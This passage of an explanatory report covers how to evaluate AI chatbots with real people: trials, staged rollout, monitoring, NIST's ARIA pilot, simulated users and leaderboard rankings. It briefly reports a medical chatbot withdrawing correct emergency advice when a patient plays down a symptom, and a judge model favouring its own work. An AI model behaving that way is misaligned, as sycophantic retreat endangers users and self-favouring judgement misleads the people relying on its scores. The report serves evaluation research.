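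Randomising offices instead of individuals further increases the number of people needed, because people at the same office deal with the same staff and often have similar problems. With 50 people per office and a correlation of 0.02 between their results, the trial needs about twice as many people (1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98). That would take more than 120 offices, which few cities have. A city would probably do better to randomise individuals and track waiting times on the phone line separately.

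Detecting interactions also requires large samples. In the two-by-two example, detecting the 10-point interaction takes about 770 people in each of the four groups, compared with about 190 per group to detect an average effect of 10 points for the new model across both interfaces.

Many studies are much smaller than this. Only five of the 39 papers that Ma and colleagues reviewed had more than 30 participants. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* had three groups of 40, which gave it 80% power to detect medium-sized effects. With two groups of 40, the city could reliably detect a rise in correct decisions from 43% to about 73%, but not a much smaller one.

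### Is a trial worth the cost if the model will soon change?

At the medical trial's rate of £2.25 each, paying 3,100 people would cost about £7,000, but they would be reading invented cases. A study with real claimants, advisers' interviews and six months of follow-up would cost many times more.

Mondal and Bhardwaj reply that the cost of an evaluation should be weighed against the harm it prevents. This argument is persuasive when many people depend on the advice and mistakes are hard to undo, such as a missed benefits deadline. It is much less persuasive for a tool that the city could withdraw tomorrow without hurting anyone, but they make their demand only for systems whose release has non-trivial consequences.

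A developer may also replace the model before the trial ends. The medical trial collected its data in 2024 and appeared in 2026. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends "pinning" the model, or using one fixed version throughout, because an update partway through would combine data from two versions in one result. But the pinned version may no longer be in use by the time the trial is finished.

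The city can still use some of what it learned. Suppose the chatbot gave the right advice in 64% of conversations and three-quarters of the residents who received it acted on it, which gives the 48%. If the next model gives the right advice in 80% of conversations in a small test with residents, the city can forecast that 60% of decisions will be correct. The forecast assumes that residents will treat the new model's advice as they treated the old one's, so a second trial should check it if the stakes are high. This approach only partly solves the problem, and the 2026 guidelines also describe the speed of change as a persistent, fundamental challenge.

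### From benchmark to monitoring

Staged evaluation starts with cheap tests and moves to costly ones only if the system passes. This avoids paying for a trial with 3,100 people to discover that a chatbot doesn't know the rules. Raman and colleagues propose a version for medical chatbots. Evaluators first list how the benchmark differs from real use, then test the chatbot on a sample of real conversations and fix any large drop in accuracy. They then rank their assumptions about what users will do and test the most important ones in behavioural studies or trials. Hospitals often add silent running, in which a system works on live cases but nobody acts on its output.

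For the benefits chatbot, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | What the city does | What should stop the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Gives it past cases with known decisions | It makes more errors than trained staff, or tells people with a valid claim not to apply |
| Tests of assumptions | Gives it messages that residents actually wrote | Accuracy falls sharply without a caseworker's wording |
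| User study | Runs the randomised trial | Residents do no better than with the website and phone line, or one group does worse |
| Silent running | Has it draft replies to live enquiries, which nobody sends | It is too slow, or too many enquiries fall outside its range |
| Limited release | Offers it at one office, where staff approve each reply | Staff correct too many replies, or residents can't reach a person when it fails |
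| Monitoring | Checks a sample of conversations every month | Errors pass a limit that the city set before release |

Raman and colleagues argue that the early checks are affordable because they need only a few samples from real use. The city should plan on a few hundred. If the chatbot is right about 80% of the time, the city needs about 250 messages to measure its accuracy to within 5 percentage points.

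The order of these evaluations is open to debate. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* puts silent running before any study in which doctors see the predictions, which makes sense when bad advice could injure a patient. Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, suggest starting with red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, and using benchmarks once it is clear what to measure. They founded a company that builds evaluations, so they have an interest in the argument. Still, a city that has never seen a benefits chatbot fail would struggle to write a good benchmark for one.

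Hospitals already use silent running. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that ran for six months in 2024 at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. The model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions, and the researchers kept the predictions hidden from clinicians and compared them with the actual lengths of stay. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a team in the UK's National Health Service also hid an AI's output from radiologists. Local governance teams approved the work as a service evaluation because the AI could not affect anyone's care.

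A chatbot running silently can draft a reply to each message that a resident sends to a human adviser, but the resident's next message will respond to what the adviser wrote. Silent running therefore tests the chatbot's individual replies but not how it would handle a whole conversation. Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, describe a related method called a shadowing study, in which people see and assess the output without acting directly on it. The city's advisers could judge the drafts this way.

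For the limited release, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends explicit human approval, restricted privileges and a fallback that staff have already tested. It also advises developers to consider revalidating a system whenever they change its model, instructions, knowledge sources or interface. A benefits chatbot would need revalidation every time the benefit rules changed.

Monitoring works only if somebody has decided what would count as a problem. Suppose 5% of the chatbot's conversations contained a serious error at release, and advisers check 200 conversations a month. If the rate stays the same, they should find about ten with errors. If the city investigates whenever they find 17 or more, it will have a false alarm about one month in 40. If the true error rate doubles to 10%, the city has a roughly 80% chance of noticing in the first month. A smaller sample would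 give more false alarms or miss more real problems.

Few organisations have clear rules of this kind. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a review of frameworks for introducing medical AI, in which 84% of the frameworks covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after release. The limits that should trigger action, and who is accountable for taking it, often remain unspecified. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire their models, and cites another review that found no formal guidance for silent trials.

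### Cards, frameworks and trial guidelines

Researchers have proposed several documents that would help a city plan such an evaluation or judge somebody else's. In a BenchmarkCard, proposed by Raman and colleagues, a benchmark's designers state the benchmark's assumptions: who wrote the cases, whether the cases contain all the necessary information, whether the model gets one message or a conversation, who makes the final decision and which outcome the score measures. A buyer then notes which of these conditions hold in its own setting. For example, if caseworkers wrote complete cases for a benefits benchmark, the city would note that its residents leave out necessary information.

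Raman and colleagues filled in cards for the medical trial and one other study after the results of both were published. They describe the cards as "proposed but not validated", and nobody has yet used one to predict a gap in advance.

The SPHERE card describes an evaluation instead of a benchmark. It records what the researchers evaluated, how they did it, who took part, how long it lasted and how they checked that the method was sound. When Ma and colleagues applied it to the 39 papers, they found only two systems that people had used in real life.

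Ma and colleagues also gave the card to four people. Two researchers filled one in for their own published papers, and both then considered adding a long-term study. Two doctoral students planned how to reproduce a paper from outside their own field, first without its card and then with it. One noticed the paper's automated evaluation only after reading the card. These results are encouraging, but the trial was tiny, and Ma and colleagues warn that researchers might fill in the card just for show.

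The four-stage framework of Mondal and Bhardwaj is so far only a proposal. Evaluators identify the people affected and their goals, choose measures of what those people should become able to do, predict how using the system will change this over time, and then measure the change. They define utility as

utility = capability after using the system − capability before

and calculate it separately for each group and goal. "Before" can also mean what the same person could do at that moment without the system. In their example, a company wants to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant that does well on benchmarks. Its utility is +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for junior ones and −0.5 for security review. The example shows why an average could mislead the company, but the assistant and its scores are hypothetical.

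Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2026), in *CIRCLE*, propose a similar process with six stages, from asking local people what worries them to monitoring the system after release. They give the example of a school where teachers and pupils might rely too much on a chatbot, but they don't report a trial. They concede that many teams could not sustain this work alone, and call for shared methods and support.

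The 2026 guidelines for randomised trials are the most detailed of these documents, with 33 recommendations on matters such as ChatGPT use in the control group and differences between novices and experts. For new claims about AI's effects, they lower the accepted false-positive rate from the usual 5% to 0.5%, because early mistakes can mislead a young field. At that rate, the city would need about 2,630 people per group instead of 1,550 to detect a 5-point rise.

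Under the guidelines, researchers should also state who took part, what help each group had, how large the effect was, how long the study lasted and the limits of the conclusion, which addresses the objection that one trial's result may not hold elsewhere. The city might report that, among residents who sought benefits advice in one year, being offered a pinned version of the chatbot raised correct decisions after a week by 5 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 8.5), compared with the city's website and phone line. A claim about other cities or later models would need more evidence.

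That makes the claim more accurate, but it doesn't show that the result would hold elsewhere. The guidelines cite research in the social and behavioural sciences in which repeated studies typically found effects less than half as large as the originals. A second city should therefore not count on a 5-point effect. The best remedy is to run the same trial in several places. The guidelines are also untested. Their developers don't yet know whether following them improves research, and they call for expert review and pilots before anyone relies on them.

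### The ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried a combined design in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. The programme began in 2024 under Reva Schwartz, who later co-wrote *CIRCLE*. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). NIST evaluated them using model testing with prepared prompts, red teaming, and field testing, in which people used the applications for realistic tasks.

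The pilot tested applications in three scenarios: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around a person's diet, and planning trips. Each stood in for something more serious. Keeping a plot twist secret, for instance, represented protecting private or dangerous information. The pilot's scores can't show whether success at one predicts success at the other, which is a question of construct validity.

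Annotators and testers assessed the conversations, and NIST combined their answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. NIST (2025) gives three examples:

| Risk score | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

The trip planner and the TV guide looked safer with the prepared prompts than with field testers, while the meal planner looked riskier. Users' opinions, which count towards the field scores, partly explain the difference, but the annotators' labels alone show the same pattern. The small number of prompts is a likelier explanation. The meal planner's model test consisted of eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including one asking for food that was "the more raw, the better".

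These scores can't rank the three applications because each did a different task. *Branching Out* (2025), which explains the scoring method, notes that the pilot results do not yet account for measurement uncertainty, so some of the differences within a column may be noise.

Seven annotators worked on 508 conversations. Of the 267 judgements that NIST lists as calibrated, 49 (18%) recorded a broken guardrail, meaning that the application released forbidden information or withheld permitted information. The pilot included people who were trying to make the applications fail, so the 18% is not a failure rate for ordinary use.

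The field test also lacked two parts of the benefits trial. Every tester had an application to use, so the scores can't show whether people would have planned better meals with a cookbook or a search engine. Testers reported on a questionnaire how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but no one checked later whether they had cooked it or whether it suited their diet.

ARIA does not certify products, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. In August 2026, NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a four-stage method that organisations can adapt to their own systems, and took comments until 6 October. In September, it published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations, according to its list of publications.

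## Can simulated users and recorded conversations replace live participants?

A city that wants to compare ten versions of its benefits chatbot can't run ten trials with 3,100 people each. It could have a language model play the residents, reuse residents' past questions, or choose the chatbot that gets the most votes on a public website. All three options are cheap. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of simulated users at less than 3% of the cost of human evaluation.

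### How a simulated user works

The city would give one language model a persona and a goal. The persona might be a 62-year-old tenant who has just lost a job and writes short messages on a phone, and the goal might be to find out which benefits to claim. A program would pass messages between this model and the chatbot, which couldn't see the persona. Once the model had enough information, it would list the benefits to claim, and the program would compare the list with an adviser's answer.

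Bean and colleagues tested this method by repeating their medical trial with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They gave it a vignette and told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday words, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. It had 300 conversations, ten for each of the 30 combinations of chatbot and vignette.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right level of care in 57.3%. Real participants using the same chatbots reached at most 34.5% and 44.2%. The simulated patients also varied far less, so running the simulation ten times was not equivalent to testing ten different people. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one. If each had an independent 57% chance of being right, this would happen in less than 1% of combinations.

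A simulation that overestimates everyone's performance could still show which illnesses people will have trouble with. To check, the researchers fitted a line predicting people's accuracy on each vignette from the simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point difference between two vignettes in the simulation corresponded to a 10-point difference among people. The three chatbots' slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so there was no sign of a relationship. Each line was fitted to only ten vignettes, and the margins of error are 0.29 or more, so a weak relationship remains possible.

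### Training a simulated user on real conversations

Chang and colleagues got better results in *ChatBench* by training the simulated user on real people's conversations. Their simulator, also GPT-4o, writes an opening message about an exam question. After each reply, it either submits an answer or writes another message. The researchers trained it on conversations about 237 questions, then had it discuss the other 159 with the same two chatbots. The table shows how well three methods predicted real users' accuracy on the new questions.

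| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o users | Correlation, Llama-3.1-8b users |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, free-text answers | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulator predicted users' accuracy less well than a test of the model alone, mainly because it rarely made the mistakes people make. Training raised the correlations by 22 and 26 points, but for users of Llama, the trained simulator predicted accuracy only slightly better than the model-alone test.

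These results don't contradict the medical ones, because Chang and colleagues trained their simulator and Bean and colleagues did not. Exam questions are also easier to pass on to a chatbot in full than symptoms are. Chang and colleagues tested their simulator under favourable conditions, with the same task, chatbots and pool of paid workers as in the training data. They used new questions but not a new chatbot, so the study doesn't show that a simulator trained on conversations with one model can predict how people will do with a later one.

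*SimulatorArena* found a similar benefit from real users' data. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which people got help with mathematics or with writing a document, then compared people's ratings of the chatbots with ratings based on simulated conversations. Giving the simulator a detailed profile of each user's knowledge and habits raised the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. The researchers extracted those profiles from the same users' conversations, so a product without users would not have them.

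### Simulated customers are too patient

Several studies from 2026 compared simulated and real users directly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators. Both groups played customers of an airline or a shop in the same 165 tasks, and the same AI agent served them all. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 recorded chatbot conversations with new ones in which simulators attempted the real users' tasks.

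The other two comparisons stopped real conversations partway and asked a simulator to write the user's next message. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom eventually paid. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used recorded chats in which the assistant had just challenged or endorsed the user's opinion.

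| Comparison | Real people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent completed (Zhou and colleagues) | 63.6% | up to 77.8% |
| Words the user wrote per conversation (Liu and colleagues) | 150 | 309 to 2,102 |
| Messages resisting the sale, from customers who never bought (Chen) | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Users who objected after a challenge (Huang) | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| Users who objected after an endorsement (Huang) | 8.2% | 27.1% |

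The word counts are for simulators that work from instructions alone, which write too much. A model trained on real users' messages had the opposite problem, writing only 90 words per conversation. The last two rows cover one GPT simulator.

Simulated customers made the agent's job easier by supplying order numbers and other details before the agent asked, staying polite and rarely showing frustration. A test may overstate an agent's ability if the agent never has to ask for a missing detail. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) likewise found that people used 34 words for each part of a task, 40% fewer than any simulator it tested.

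In the sales conversations, the simulator imitated eventual buyers almost perfectly but made the other customers far too interested. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. When Chen told the simulator that customers could lose interest, its average error fell to a fifth, but it then made buyers too reluctant. A simulation of the city's benefits chatbot could similarly leave out the residents who give up halfway through, and they may be the ones who most need help.

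Simulators also differ from one another. The one in the table objected mainly when the assistant was factually wrong, even if the assistant had agreed with it. This makes it a poor test of sycophancy, because it puts little pressure on an assistant that is right. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators were closer to people in how much more they objected after a challenge, but all three objected too often overall. Language models labelled the messages for both Chen and Huang, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

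Using a more capable model or improving its instructions does not reliably make a simulated user more realistic. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's general ability poorly predicted how well it imitated people. When they rewrote one simulator's instructions based on their findings, some of its behaviour became more realistic, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

### A good average can hide two errors

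In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They set the levels by how often an agent succeeded with a simulated user, from 0% to 100%, so the agent's average success rate with simulated users was 50% by design. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, which seems close to that average.

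But with people, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and in only 39.0% of those it had completed 60% of the time. Chance explains part of this, because the researchers simulated each task only five times, and the agent can fail a task five times through bad luck. The average also hid a difference between groups. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was therefore about right for the first group but overestimated success for the second by nearly 11 points.

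The choice of simulator also affects the score. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when a newer Claude model replaced an older one as the simulated customer. A developer who changed the agent and the simulator together could mistake the simulator's effect for an improvement in the agent.

Simulations can still rank systems. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries each compared four chatbots. GPT-4o then repeated the experiment using a profile of each person. It recovered the broad order of the chatbots but was much worse at predicting an individual's judgements than people were at repeating their own.

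Simulated users are also good at finding faults, even if they don't behave like typical users. In *SIM-UT* (2026), simulated patients tested medical chatbots over WhatsApp. In one conversation, the chatbot correctly told the patient to seek emergency care, then withdrew the advice when the patient played down the symptom without giving new information. Developers should fix this fault even if it is rare. They should also read the conversations that seem to go well, because *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that the simulated user had broken its instructions in nearly a quarter of an agent's successful runs.

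### Reusing what people have already asked

Some benchmarks take their tasks from recorded requests by real users. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M each contain about a million conversations with chatbots. WildBench selected 1,024 difficult tasks from such conversations and scores models' answers with checklists. RealClawBench rebuilt the computing environments for 281 requests from software developers, so that a program can check whether a new model completes the work.

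In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) took 178 requests from scientists and other users of their company's research assistant. They kept the original wording and any attached files, which 70% of the requests had. Nine models attempted every request, and three language models judged the written replies and any files produced. Nearly half of the runs produced no file, a failure that a multiple-choice exam could not detect.

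However, realistic questions have no answer key. The judges put the nine models in nearly the same order, but their average scores ranged from 5.37 to 6.38 out of 10. One judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models tested and favoured its own work by 0.83 points, about twice the gap between the top two models. No scientist scored any of the runs. *K-Bench* is therefore better evidence of which models did best than of whether a scientist would accept their work.

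The researchers also discarded everything the users wrote after the first message, with good reason, since a user's second message responds to the first answer. *PersonaForge* (2026) found that users pointed out errors in 38.7% of longer sessions with AI agents. If a resident wrote "no, I rent" because the old chatbot had assumed they owned their home, that message makes no sense after a reply from a new chatbot that didn't assume this. Importance weighting can't correct for this, because the old chatbot will almost never have written the reply that the new one would give.

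Some benchmarks include the user's later messages but fix them in advance. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) turns recorded medical conversations into 500 cases that reveal the patient's situation in up to three steps. When the right response was to ask for more information, models given a short instruction to be brief, safe and practical asked only 33.5% of the time. The benchmark can show how often models ask, but not whether a better question would have led the patient to mention a missing symptom, because the patient's next message arrives whether or not the model asked for it.

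Recorded conversations also end when the user leaves, so they don't show whether a scientist used the analysis or a patient went to hospital. They contain nothing from people who never tried the product.

### Rankings by public vote

On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors ask their own questions and vote without knowing which two models they are comparing. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which takes the strength of each opponent into account. On the usual scale:

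chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A 100-point lead means that a model wins about 64% of the time. The votes come from real people asking their own questions, but each vote records only which answer the person preferred when they read it, not whether that answer was correct or proved useful later.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons and found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. To show how this can raise a model's ranking, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

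That 17-point difference was chance, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But a company that submitted 27 equally good versions and kept the highest score could expect to gain about 20 points from luck alone. New votes after the release would remove the gain from luck, but not the advantage of having chosen the version that this site's voters liked best.

Companies can also train on the questions they receive through the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received 30%. In an experiment, training on more of this data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test made from similar questions, but helped little on other tasks.

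In December 2024, the site's operators published a policy promising to show models to visitors at a consistent rate. Singh and colleagues still found that a single Google or OpenAI model could appear in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while no model from Reka, a small company, appeared in more than 3.3%. They also found no private tests by academic laboratories between January and March 2025. The critics had an interest too, because several worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. Their figures cover the site up to April 2025 and don't describe its current rules.

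### Which decisions each substitute can support

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems widely in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and both easy and hard cases. If the two rankings differ, developers should use the one from the tests with people.

The smaller set can also correct the simulation. Suppose simulated residents make the right decision in 70% of 1,000 cases. Real residents try 200 of those cases and get 52% right, while the simulated ones get 68% on the same 200. The simulation was 16 points too high, so the city's best estimate for all 1,000 is about 54%. With the best weighting and a very large simulation, the share of real participants that the city would still need for the same precision is roughly

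1 − r²

where r is the correlation between simulated and real results on the same cases. A correlation of 0.65 would reduce the number of participants by 42% at most, and a correlation of zero would save nobody. *ChatBench*'s 0.65 compares averages for whole questions, so the saving on individual participants would be smaller.

| Substitute | Decision it can support | Check against real people |
|---|---|---|
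| Simulated user working from instructions | Which faults to fix, and which versions to test on people | People repeat a sample of the tasks, with results for each group |
| Simulated user trained on real conversations | How users will probably do on new questions of the same kind | Compare with users left out of the training, and again whenever the chatbot changes |
| Recorded requests | Which models handle the first request well | Experts grade a sample, and new users continue the conversation |
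| Public vote | Which general-purpose chatbots to shortlist | The buyer's own users try the shortlist on their own tasks |

If a wrong answer could cost a resident their rent money, the city should use these methods to choose what to test in a trial with residents, then decide whether to release the chatbot based on the trial's results.
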